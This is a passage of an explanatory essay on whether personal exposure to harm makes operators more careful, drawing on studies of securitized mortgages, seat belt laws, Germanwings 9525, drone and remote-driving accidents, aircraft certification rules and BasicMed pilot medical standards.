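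Lenders may sell different loans from the ones they keep, which makes the two hard to compare. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, tried to get around this with a rule of thumb in the mortgage market. Buyers were much more willing to buy loans made to people with credit scores above 620 than loans made to people with scores below it. Borrowers with a score of 621 are hardly a better risk than those with 619, so if lenders checked both groups equally carefully, they should default at almost the same rate.

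Borrowers just above the cutoff defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it, despite their slightly better scores. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan easily. They found the effect in loans that required little paperwork. For those loans, a lender had to ask questions and use judgement to find out whether the borrower could pay, and a buyer could not easily tell whether it had.

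*Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) explains the same pattern differently. It traces the 620 cutoff to guidelines written for lenders rather than for the buyers of loans. A lender that follows such a guideline looks harder at applicants who score below 620 and rejects more of the weak ones. The borrowers it accepts just below the cutoff will therefore default less often than those just above it, even if the lender keeps every loan.

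In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, an earlier account of their work, Bubb and Kaufman noted that the original data covered only loans that lenders had sold. With broader data, they found that lenders also changed how they checked borrowers at cutoffs where the chance of resale stayed the same. They concluded that the cutoffs provide no evidence about how resale affects the care lenders take.

The original team replied that this analysis wrongly mixed loans sold to private firms with loans sold to the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little paperwork. Three of its members, Keys, Seru and Vig, then made a broader comparison of prime and subprime loans, including loans that banks had kept, in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They again found that lenders screened subprime borrowers with little paperwork less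 carefully, and linked this to how often lenders sold such loans and how long a sale took. The time matters because a lender still bears the loss if a borrower defaults before the sale.

The 10% to 25% figure is therefore a poor measure of how exposure affects default rates. If default rates can jump at a cutoff where the lender's exposure does not change, the jump at 620 may have nothing to do with exposure. The later study makes it plausible that resale did some harm in one part of the market. But resale can't easily explain the overall decline in lending standards, because the share of new US mortgage lending that went into securities was already about 65% in 1993, compared with about 68% in 2006.

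Congress acted on the theory anyway in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which generally requires firms that bundle loans to keep at least 5% of the risk. Whether this makes them more careful depends largely on which losses they keep. A firm that must absorb the first losses on a bundle has far more reason to check the loans than one that takes 5% of every loss. A 5% share may therefore be useful, even though the operator in the worked example of care and accidents took no care when bearing 10% of the harm.

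### Seat belts

Peltzman's argument about seat belts offers a way to test whether drivers are safer when they could be hurt themselves. A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a serious crash by about half. In the worked example, a reduction of that size made the driver's accidents four times as frequent. If real drivers respond even roughly this way, there should be extra deaths among people outside the car.

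In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, Cohen and Einav (2003) collected annual data on belt use and road deaths in every US state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, a period in which every state except New Hampshire passed a seat belt law. Simply comparing belt use with deaths could mislead, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, so they used the changes in belt use that the laws produced.

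Higher seat belt use reduced deaths overall, and seat belt laws were associated with a 4% to 6% fall in deaths among people in cars. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that wearing belts made drivers more careless. If belted drivers had become much more dangerous, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died.

The benefit was smaller than the US government's road safety agency had assumed. Careless driving is one possible reason, but it should also have increased deaths outside the car. Or the most reckless drivers may have ignored the laws, so the people who started wearing belts were those least likely to need them.

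Later work supports the main result. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced the original estimates and then added data from 1998 to 2019. During those years, 21 states began letting police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seatbelt, where previously police had needed another reason. They also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can give wrong results when states adopt laws at different times and the laws' effects change over the years. The stricter laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

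This counts against Peltzman's original claim of a near-total offset, but a small one is still possible. Pedestrian deaths vary for many reasons, which could hide a slight increase in careless driving, and Crandall and Graham found some offsetting behaviour. Making crashes much less deadly for drivers seems to have made them only slightly less careful, if at all.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died. BEA, the French air accident investigator, concluded in its *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) that Lubitz had acted intentionally while suffering from a severe mental disorder.

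In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Sharing the danger did not deter the co-pilot, because he meant to die. The captain had every reason to save the aircraft, but he could not get through the cockpit door, which airlines had reinforced to keep attackers out.

The threat to Lubitz's career probably made matters worse. He had consulted dozens of doctors in the weeks before the crash, and none of them alerted the authorities, according to CBS News' *Report on crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 released*. German rules did not make clear when a danger to the public outweighs a patient's privacy. Lubitz did not report his condition either. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly, and noted that he had no insurance against the resulting loss of income. He did have a policy that would have made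 a single payment of about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost him.

The threat of losing a licence gives a sick pilot a reason to hide his illness, so it can keep in the cockpit the very person the medical examination is meant to remove. The BEA therefore made recommendations on softening the consequences of losing a licence and on programmes in which pilots support one another. It wanted to reduce one personal risk to pilots in order to learn about a danger that their fear of death could not prevent.

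Deliberate crashes are rare, but it is hard to say how rare. The BEA found that information on earlier cases was limited and difficult to obtain. In the United States, the NTSB includes suicide and sabotage in its accident counts but not in its accident rates. The official rate can therefore be low even if personal risk does not deter some pilots from crashing deliberately.

### Money and bodily danger

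The New England bankers took more risks when they had less to lose, while drivers hardly changed their behaviour when belts made crashes less deadly. These findings don't show that people care more about money than about their lives, because none of the researchers compared the two kinds of loss in the same operators, and other differences between banking and driving could alone explain the results.

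Bankers and drivers differ partly in what they gain from taking a risk. A reckless loan could earn a banker a good deal if the borrower repaid it, and a property law let him keep that gain while shielding his household from part of the loss, whereas a driver who speeds saves a few minutes. Bankers also decide on loans one at a time, with figures in front of them, while much of a driver's care is habit. A change in the law is more likely to affect a calculated choice than a habit. If this is right, a pilot under pressure to complete a profitable flight may respond to personal risk more like a banker when she decides whether to go, and more like a driver once she is in the air.

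The size of the change in exposure could matter too. A belted driver can still die in a crash, or face pain, a lawsuit and a wrecked car. In the worked example, cutting the operator's share of the harm by 30% did not affect her care, but cutting it by 90% ended it. Drivers may have ignored the protection of a belt because they still had so much to lose. Bankers whose wives' assets were protected could likewise still lose their own savings. These studies measure what happens when exposure falls, so they don't show that care would decline just as gently if exposure disappeared.

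In the cases studied, sharing the risk seems to have only a modest effect compared with training, equipment and organisation. Even the disputed loan study found a difference in defaults of at most about 25%, whereas fatal accident rates differ a hundredfold between two groups of pilots who are both aboard. But every airline in those statistics had a crew whose lives were at stake, so the figures don't show how well the same checklists and training would work for pilots whom a crash could not hurt. The accident records of remotely flown drones are worth examining for that reason.

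## Do people take more risks when they control a machine from a distance?

Military drones have crashed far more often than crewed military aircraft. This could be partly because pilots take less care when a crash cannot hurt them, but drones have also had cheaper parts, worse controls and delayed signals, and accident statistics cannot separate these causes. A few experiments provide more direct evidence. They show that people control machines less smoothly from a distance, probably because they see and feel less, but none shows that people become reckless.

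### Accident rates

Hobbs, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, collected early accident figures for drones. In the early 2000s, some drones had 30 to 300 times the accident rate of general aviation. US Customs and Border Protection, whose drone crashed at Nogales, had 53 accidents per 100,000 hours with its MQ-9s (the military name for the Predator B) from 2006 to 2010, but it flew too few hours for the rate to be reliable.

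The table shows two of Hobbs's comparisons with crewed aircraft and a later one from Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). All rates are per 100,000 flight hours.

| US service | Period | Events counted | Drones | Crewed aircraft | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Published 2013 | Reported accidents | 49.3 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Air Force | 2015 | Aircraft destroyed | 4.0 (MQ-9 only) | 0.41 | 10 |
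| Air Force | Fiscal 2023 | Class A accidents | 2.91 | 1.18 | 2.5 |

The Army acknowledged that many drone accidents went unreported, so its true gap may have been larger. Hobbs considers counts of destroyed aircraft more reliable, because services are less likely to miss them or define them differently. A Class A accident is one that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. The two Air Force rows cover different events, so the drop in the ratio from 10 to 2.5 does not show that drones became four times safer relative to crewed aircraft.

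The improvement is smaller when only Class A accidents are counted. Air Force drones had 3.8 such accidents per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. The rate was 3.58 in 2016 and 2.91 in 2023, though 2023 was the worst year since 2016. An Air Force safety engineer attributed the early progress to redesign. As in private flying, safety improved even though the danger to pilots did not change.

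The 2011 rate was also lower than that of the F-16, a crewed fighter. Fighters fly fast and manoeuvre hard, so this does not show that distance makes pilots safer, and the result of such a comparison depends heavily on the aircraft chosen. Rates for crewed aircraft also change over time. Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that the rate of severe accidents across the US military was 55% higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier.

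A commander of Predators, the MQ-9's smaller predecessor, once told reporters that calling them accident-prone was unfair, because the small fleet flew about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 wing in combat. Those extra hours explain a high number of crashes but not a high rate per hour. A better argument is that the Predator's accident rate, then about 6.6 per 100,000 hours, was falling faster than the F-16's had when the F-16 was new, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Many crewed aircraft have had decades of fixes, so part of the gap in accident rates may exist because drone technology is newer.

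### Other reasons drones crash

Hobbs attributes part of the gap to uncertified parts and a lack of backup systems. Some failures have little to do with how a pilot flies. The Air Force lost a $13 million MQ-9 in the Mediterranean after its propeller came off (*Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). According to the accident report, a ring with a history of excessive wear may have worn out before it was due for replacement at about 1,500 flight hours.

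Drones may have cheap parts because nobody is aboard. In Shavell's model, the best level of care depends on how much harm an accident would do. A drone that falls into the sea does much less harm than an aircraft that falls with its crew, so even a buyer who gave full weight to everyone's losses would spend less on preventing drone crashes. Some of the extra accidents may therefore result from a reasonable purchasing decision, made before any pilot flew the drone.

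Many control stations have been badly designed. One pilot quoted by Hobbs shut down his engine while lowering the landing gear, because the two switches were next to each other and he was in a hurry. Air traffic controllers sometimes ask a pilot to make an aircraft stand out on their radar screens. A pilot aboard does this in one step, but the pilot of NASA's Ikhana drone had to take seven steps with a trackball.

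Signals also take time to travel and be processed. A command sent through a nearby antenna reaches the drone in about a tenth of a second, but a satellite link can delay the visible response by a second or more. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second can make it harder to follow a moving target. Nearly all drones therefore need some automation, and the pilot mostly supervises it.

A remote pilot cannot hear hail, smell smoke or feel turbulence. One pilot did not notice a stuck throttle until his drone had climbed 300 feet past the altitude he had set. Another apparently did not know that his aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. If either had been aboard, he would have physically felt that something was wrong, whether or not he was afraid.

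Boredom is harder to interpret. Predator pilots reported a lot of boredom and chronic fatigue. Danger might have kept them more alert, but the researchers who found this considered the control room a major cause, and a quiet, comfortable room can make anyone drowsy.

Distance does not always leave a pilot with less information. Hobbs expects that a remote pilot with a good traffic display will almost certainly know more about nearby aircraft than a pilot who relies on looking out of the window. One remote pilot saw on his display that another aircraft was converging with his and asked air traffic control about it, but they had no information. He found the aircraft with his camera and steered away. The other pilot seemed unaware of him.

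Accident investigations have not established how much the pilot's attitude matters. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of research on drone pilots, finds that errors of skill and the conditions that lead to unsafe acts contribute to accidents most often. But most of the analyses it covers used one standard classification of human error or a variant of it, and Joslin notes that this classification does not directly address the lack of shared fate. Investigators who used it could therefore have missed the effect of that lack. According to the review, findings about large military drones flown by teams also may not apply to small civilian ones flown by one person.

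### Experiments with moving cockpits

Joslin writes that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when a moving control station gives them a sense of shared fate with the aircraft. He refers to "numerous studies" but names none. The idea goes back at least to Hing and Oh's moving cockpit, described in the collection introduced by Valavanis and colleagues. Experts who reconstruct accidents had noticed that drone pilots often made needlessly risky manoeuvres.

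Hing and Oh tested only the equipment, so their paper does not show whether feeling the aircraft's motion makes pilots more cautious. They moved the cockpit with a hand-held sensor, used the cockpit's controls to move a model aircraft's control surfaces, and replayed the motion from a recorded flight. During the replay, a sensor error from that flight pushed the cockpit to the limit of its travel.

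Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues, in *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*, reported what they believed was the first systematic test of whether such motion helps people fly. They seated volunteers in a cabin on the end of a large robot arm and asked them to fly a small four-rotor drone a few metres across a hall, then hold it almost still for three seconds. Of 16 volunteers, four could not do the task at all, which left 12 for the analysis. Each flew both the real drone and a simulated one under three conditions, in varying order:

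- **Matching motion.** The cabin tilted as the drone tilted, by three times as much so that the volunteer could feel it.
- **Guiding motion.** The cabin gave a sensation of acceleration towards the target, whatever the drone was doing.
- **No motion.** The volunteer had only the camera picture.

When the cabin moved to match the drone, people moved the control stick less than when the cabin stayed still, by about 13% with the real drone and 22% with a simulated one. They did not finish any sooner. With the real drone, average times ranged from 67 to 72 seconds, and the differences could be due to chance. With the simulated drone, people were fastest when the cabin stayed still.

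Robuffo Giordano and colleagues describe the gentler control as an effect of shared fate, but attribute it to better awareness of what the drone was doing. The results with the guiding motion support that explanation. This motion also moved people, but they used the stick about as much as when the cabin was still. If any physical sensation of movement made people cautious, the guiding motion should have had some effect too.

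The experiment varied the information the volunteers received, but a crash would not have hurt them in any condition, so it could not have detected an effect of fear. The task also offered no reward for taking a chance, and software kept the drone away from the walls. A person who moves the control stick gently may still make risky decisions, such as flying into a storm.

Joslin's other evidence is a set of remarks by US military drone crews during accidents, which he takes as signs of a detached attitude. The remarks sound casual, but some show confusion. One crew member said "we're not sure what the aircraft is doing" shortly before reporting the crash. Joslin does not compare these remarks with any from crews aboard crashing aircraft, so a reader cannot tell how much of the tone comes from distance.

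### Experiments with remote driving

Cars allow a more direct comparison, because the same person can drive the same car from inside or remotely. Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving*, had five people drive an experimental car on two courses, one around cones and one along a curving line of tape. The drivers then repeated both courses from an office about 100 metres away, using screens, a steering wheel and pedals. Each driver tried three kinds of steering resistance, which gave 15 runs of each course from inside the car and 15 from the office.

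The remote drivers drove slightly slower than people did from inside the car, which suggests that distance doesn't simply make people bolder. They averaged 19.7 seconds on the cone course, compared with 19.2 from inside the car, and 22.1 seconds on the taped course, compared with 21.3. But they turned the wheel further around the cones, and the car's sideways acceleration was greater. On the taped course, they strayed further from the line and corrected their steering more often.

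Sideways acceleration in a turn is v²/r, where v is the car's speed and r is the radius of the turn. Driving more slowly should reduce it, so the increase must have come from sharper turns. Zhao and colleagues think the drivers judged distance and speed poorly on the screens and had to make larger corrections. They attribute the lower speed to caution, since the drivers knew they were getting less information.

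Trouble perceiving the surroundings could also explain the risky manoeuvres that led Hing and Oh to their hypothesis. An investigator who saw only the car's sharp turns might conclude that the driver had been aggressive, when she was driving slowly and struggling to see where the cones were. Rough handling is weak evidence that an operator is willing to take risks unless the investigator also knows what the operator could perceive.

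The experiment has several weaknesses. It had only five drivers, and repeated runs by the same person provide less evidence than runs by different people. Everyone drove from inside the car first, so practice may have made remote driving look better than it was, or tiredness may have made it look worse. Speed was also limited to 18 km/h. A driver inside the car was in hardly any danger among the cones, so moving her to the office mainly changed what she could sense and barely reduced her personal risk.

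The drivers tended to feel unsafe when driving remotely, even though they were sitting in an office. An operator's sense of danger may therefore depend on how much control she feels she has, as well as on whether she could be hurt. If so, removing the physical danger may not remove the unease that makes people slow down.

Papaioannou, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Occupants' Motion Comfort and Driver's Feel*, analysed the cone course from the same experiment. Drivers turned the wheel about 25% faster when driving remotely, and a measure of how sick the car's motion would make its occupants rose by about the same amount. Two of the five drivers regularly drove remotely for Einride, which makes automated lorries. All five finished without a collision or loss of control.

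The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology tested whether a moving seat or platform would help remote drivers. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) compared driving from inside the car with remote driving, with and without artificial motion. Remote driving was significantly worse in both performance and experience, and motion made no noticeable difference at low speed. DLR suggests that simpler stations may be enough for places such as car parks and industrial sites, though motion may still matter at higher speeds. Robuffo Giordano and colleagues had found that motion made control gentler but did not shorten completion time, so the evidence that motion improves safety is weak so far.

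A newer trial shows that poorer information can change driving even when the danger stays the same. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people in a driving simulator took over from an automated car when it could not cope, for example when pedestrians appeared unexpectedly or a railway crossing malfunctioned. The researchers added signal delay and reduced video quality, separately and together. Both changes made the work more demanding and had a modest effect on driving. With an extra delay of 0.3 seconds and fairly good video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition, but with the same delay and poor video, the researchers could not show that it stayed within that range.

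### Has anyone answered Hobbs's question?

Hobbs asked whether a lack of shared fate changes pilots' decisions, and nobody has answered that question. The experiments mainly measured how people handled a machine once it was moving. Hobbs's question also covers whether pilots would take off in bad weather, continue with a failing radio link or give up a safety margin to finish a job.

One of the pilots he quotes made such a decision about a drone that was programmed to turn for home whenever it lost its radio link for long enough. The drone kept losing the link, turning round, reconnecting and going back to its mission, which used up fuel. The pilot raised the time limit to just under the length of the whole mission, which largely disabled the safeguard. A pilot on board might have been less willing to do that, but people in cockpits also override alarms that go off too often. Without a comparison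 with pilots on board, the story shows only that remote pilots face choices that personal danger could affect.

The 2026 review presents shared fate as a suggestion by Wheatcroft and colleagues that matches Hing and Oh's hypothesis. Wheatcroft and colleagues tested decisions at different levels of danger, but they compared professional pilots, private pilots, video gamers and a control group rather than people with different amounts to lose. The professional pilots and gamers performed similarly and were more confident than the others. That may help an employer decide whom to recruit, but it reveals little about how physical danger affects a given pilot.

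To isolate the effect of personal danger, researchers would have to give people the same screens, controls and delays and change only what they lose in a crash. None of these experiments did this. The evidence therefore supports better displays and shorter delays, which would help however much personal danger affects risk-taking. It does not show that danger has no effect, particularly at high speed or when an employer is pressing the operator to finish.

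### Choosing where to crash

Distance may sometimes protect third parties, because a remote pilot can sacrifice the aircraft without endangering herself. If an engine fails, a pilot aboard looks for an airport, then for anywhere else she might land. She can count the landing as a success if everyone aboard is unhurt, even if it wrecks the aircraft. Hobbs calls this the "manned mindset" and argues that it may not suit drones, since the people in danger are on the ground or in other aircraft.

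A pilot's fear for her own life usually protects other people too, because a crash she avoids cannot hurt anyone. But her safety and theirs can conflict once the aircraft is certain to come down. A crowded beach may give the pilot her best chance of survival, while a rocky hillside would be safer for everyone else. A remote pilot does not have to weigh her life against theirs. She can try to land, release a parachute if the drone has one, or use a flight termination system, which brings the aircraft down in a controlled crash.

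Steering a failing drone away from people works best with planning. When NASA used its Ikhana drone to monitor wildfires in the western United States in 2007, the agency identified more than 280 places where the aircraft could land or crash in an emergency. If the engine had failed permanently, the pilot could have directed the drone to glide to one of them. She might still have had to check early, through the camera, that nobody was there, because a drone can lose its radio link as it descends.

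A pilot who does not understand the emergency, like the one at Nogales, cannot make much use of these options. The drone's value can also distort the decision. A remote pilot is in no physical danger, but if she fears for her job, she may put her employer's property ahead of other people's safety and try to bring a $13 million aircraft back over houses to a runway when she should crash it in a field.

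The termination system adds a danger of its own. The first loss of a Global Hawk, a large military surveillance drone, happened because someone sent the termination message by mistake. Hobbs and a colleague recommend requiring the pilot to take two different actions to trigger such a system, with visible and audible warnings before the final step.

Nobody has shown how often deliberate crashes have spared people on the ground. In 2008, Hing and Oh knew of only one documented civilian death from a military drone accident. But according to Joslin, aviation authorities have banned flights over people or required extensive precautions, so a low death toll may be due more to where drones fly than to their pilots' choices. A deliberate crash is also an option only when the aircraft is empty. The ground pilot of Joslin's airliner could not crash it to protect people below without killing the passengers.

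## What do certification and licensing add when the operator is exposed?

An airline captain has a strong reason to want her flight to land safely, but she cannot inspect the wiring behind the cockpit panels or check the manufacturer's calculations for the wing, and she may not know that she has a heart condition. Aviation authorities therefore approve the aircraft, the pilot and the airline separately, and keep checking them afterwards.

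### The layers of approval

In the United States, a manufacturer first earns a type certificate from the FAA by showing that its design meets the agency's requirements, then a production certificate by showing that its factory can build copies that match. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly. A mechanic must inspect most private aircraft every year, while airlines follow a continuous maintenance programme.

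A would-be private pilot has to pass two tests. The first consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as weather and navigation. She usually needs at least 40 hours of flying before the second, in which an examiner questions her and flies with her to watch her carry out set manoeuvres. In a steep turn, for example, she must stay within 100 feet of her starting altitude. Airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying and must pass harder tests.

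A doctor appointed by the FAA also examines the pilot, every six months for an airline captain over 40 but only every five years for a private pilot under 40. Checks of flying skill differ too. A private pilot must spend at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground with an instructor every two years. An airline captain must show at least once a year, usually in a simulator, that she can handle emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off.

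The airline too needs a certificate, which depends on its managers, training, maintenance and procedures. It must also run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended this duty to charter and commuter carriers, air tour companies and some manufacturers.

Only the pilot's own certificates give her, as the operator, more to lose. The others put pressure on companies and mostly concern defects that a pilot could not find, no matter how much she feared a crash.

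### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known requirement for large aircraft covers failures of systems such as the flight controls or the electrical supply. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets the current rule, and FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains to manufacturers how to meet it. A failure counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure and that such a failure is "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean at most about once in a billion flight hours.

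Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could seriously injure a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for one that would significantly increase the crew's workload. The limits therefore get stricter as the harm increases, but a failure that would kill 300 people has the same limit as one that would kill two.

The billion comes from some rough arithmetic by British regulators. When they were setting standards for Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. System failures should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic ones and divided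 the allowance equally among them:

(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so an aircraft with 100 kinds of catastrophic failure could meet it and still average one catastrophe every 10 million hours. US airlines did better between 2001 and 2017, with one fatal accident from any cause per 16.3 million hours. The FAA has kept the British figures because aircraft designed to them have proved acceptably safe, but it does not treat them as targets for the accident rate.

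Test flights could not confirm such a number, because all US airlines together would need about 50 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead list the ways each system could fail and classify the effects. They also draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances.

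In one of the guide's examples, a part that fails once in 10 million hours has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. A second part protects against that failure. It breaks down four times in a million hours, but nobody would notice until the next inspection. Inspections are 1,000 hours apart, so by then there is a 1 in 250 chance that it has broken. The chance of both failures is one in a billion for the flight, but the design still breaks the rules because the chance of such a hidden failure may not exceed 1 in 1,000. Inspecting the second part every 250 hours would bring that chance down to the limit.

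Multiplying the failure rates of two parts gives the wrong answer if one event can disable both. A burst tyre might cut two hydraulic lines that run side by side, so engineers also have to study what else could fail in each area of the aircraft. The failure rates are uncertain, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times over the limit. But it will not accept a low calculated rate alone if experience shows that the failure can happen.

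This calculation does not cover design mistakes, because they are not random breakdowns. A complex system can have too many possible states to test them all, so its manufacturer follows a documented development process, which is stricter where a malfunction would do more harm. Self-driving software makes the testing problem much larger.

The calculation also depends on the pilot. A manufacturer may count on the crew to deal with a failure if doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength. But the FAA does not think anyone can yet reliably quantify crew errors. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed when their crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, Congress had the agency emphasise that manufacturers should document the reaction times they rely on.

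The one-in-a-billion standard makes the machinery very reliable but omits crew errors, a more common cause of accidents. EASA, the European aviation regulator, notes in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that even well-trained, healthy and alert crews make mistakes, and that crew performance was a significant factor in most accidents to large aircraft. Reducing those errors is left to training, licensing and cockpit design.

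Certification covers some dangers that fear would not lead the pilot to address, such as poor emergency exits. The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lights from the probability rule because nobody can predict the circumstances of an evacuation. It requires particular features or reliability tests instead. Under the guide, manufacturers should also consider mechanics and ground crew, whom a moving door or an electric shock could injure while the pilot is safe.

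### What the rules leave to the pilot

After all these checks, the FAA still leaves much to the pilot in command, the person with final responsibility for a flight. Section 91.3 of its rules, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), makes her the final authority on how to operate the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, though the FAA can ask her for a written report afterwards. *Who's the boss*, from the US private pilots' association AOPA, compares this authority to that of captains in the days of sail.

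The pilot also has a duty to refuse unsafe flights. Section 91.7 makes her responsible for deciding whether the aircraft is fit to fly and requires her to end the flight if it becomes unfit. A separate rule forbids her to fly if she knows of a medical condition that would disqualify her, even if her medical certificate is still valid.

Such open-ended duties make sense where the pilot knows more than any regulator could. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every combination of smoke, weather and failing instruments. A cockpit emergency closely fits Shavell's first condition for preferring liability to regulation, which is that the injurer understands the risks better than the authority does.

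Regulators can perhaps trust the pilot because she is aboard. If she breaks a rule without good reason, she endangers herself, and if she accepts a bad aircraft, she has to fly in it. A person on the ground with the same freedom to decide might use it to save her employer money.

This argument has little support in law. The FAA's definition of a pilot in command, which AOPA quotes, depends on authority, designation and holding the right certificate, not on whether the pilot is in danger. Under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones, a remote pilot has the same final authority as a pilot on board, the same right to break rules in an emergency and similar duties to refuse to fly an unsafe aircraft. But those drones weigh less than 55 pounds, and Part 107 restricts where they fly. The FAA may have trusted remote pilots because they could do less damage.

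Airlines also rely on people who are not aboard to refuse unsafe flights. Under US rules, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for releasing a flight, so either can stop it. The dispatcher could lose her licence and her job, but she is not at risk of injury in a crash.

Being aboard also doesn't reliably stop pilots from flying when they are unfit. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that health problems the pilot had not reported played a part in 5% of fatal private-flying accidents in the US in 2015. It gives this as a minimum, because investigators cannot always prove that a medicine impaired a pilot. Suicide is much rarer, accounting for about 0.3% of fatal accidents in general aviation according to *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety* (Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues, 2015). Far more of the deaths therefore seem to come from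 pilots who misjudged or hid their condition than from pilots who meant to die.

Having the pilot aboard probably matters most in a sudden emergency that threatens the whole aircraft, because no one has time to supervise her and what saves her will usually save the passengers. It is a weaker safeguard before take-off, when an illness or a worn part seems unlikely to cause trouble on that flight. Comparing how often pilots aboard and remote pilots misuse their emergency powers would test the argument directly. The written reports to the FAA could be a place to start, though they would miss cases in which a pilot should have broken a rule and didn't.

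### Relaxing the medical examination

In 2016 Congress ordered a change that removed one layer of approval for many private pilots but left them in as much danger as before. The FAA's *Alternative Pilot Physical Examination and Education Requirements* (2017) put the change into effect in May 2017. Under the new rules, called BasicMed, a pilot who has held an FAA medical certificate at any time since July 2006 can instead see an ordinary doctor every four years and take an online course every two years. At first, BasicMed pilots could fly aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds with at most six people aboard, and could not fly for pay.

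*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021) compared BasicMed pilots with holders of the third-class medical certificate, the usual one for private flying, through 2019.

| | BasicMed | Third-class certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 28,904 | 95,305 |
| Median age | 67 | 57 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 1.6 | 1.4 |

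Neither difference in accident rates was statistically significant. After adjustment for age, flying hours and other factors, the odds of an accident were 9% higher under BasicMed, with a margin of error from 9% lower to 30% higher. In March 2023 the FAA told Congress that it had found no difference in accident risk, according to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn’t Raised Accident Risk*.

The two groups of pilots did differ in health. Norris, Skaggs and Chidester (2022), in *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots*, followed 29,248 pilots from each group and recorded all deaths, not only those in flight. After adjustment for age and past medical waivers, BasicMed pilots were three times as likely as third-class pilots to die of a suddenly incapacitating cause.

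These results are compatible because private pilots spend so little time flying. The median BasicMed pilot flew about 36 hours a year, or 0.4% of the time, so a pilot's heart attack will nearly always happen on the ground. *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023) compared accidents and incidents with medical causes to those with human-factors causes from 2017 to 2019. Medical causes accounted for 2 of 214 among BasicMed pilots and 15 of 2,143 among pilots with third-class certificates.

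The comparison of accident rates was therefore very unlikely to detect a medical effect. If medical problems cause 0.7% of accidents, tripling those accidents raises the total by only 1.4%, well within Mills and Greenhaw's margin of error. Many of the BasicMed pilots had also passed an FAA examination fairly recently. Among those who had accidents, the median time since the last examination was 2.9 years. Mills and Greenhaw warn against concluding that no difference exists.

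BasicMed pilots may have stayed safe because they had their own lives to protect and grounded themselves when they felt ill, or because the old examination had never prevented many crashes. The figures fit both explanations equally well. In earlier research that Mills and Greenhaw discuss, however, pilots of light sport aircraft, who need no medical certificate, had 29.8 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 12.7 in general aviation. The difference in aircraft may explain much of that gap.

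Congress has since extended the scheme, and FAA's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2024) raised the limits to 12,500 pounds and seven people. A crash in a larger aircraft could kill more passengers and do more damage on the ground, while the pilot still has only her own life to lose. The case for an outside check is therefore stronger than it was in 2017, even if pilots look after themselves as well as before.

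### Graduated licences for young drivers

Teenage drivers risk their lives in a crash, yet they crash over four times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and older, according to *Teenagers*, Weast's research summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. They tend to overestimate their ability and underestimate the dangers of the road, so the risk to their own lives restrains them less.

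Under graduated licensing, young drivers first drive with an adult, then alone but with limits on night driving and teenage passengers, and finally without restrictions. New Zealand introduced the system in 1987, and every US state now has some version of it.

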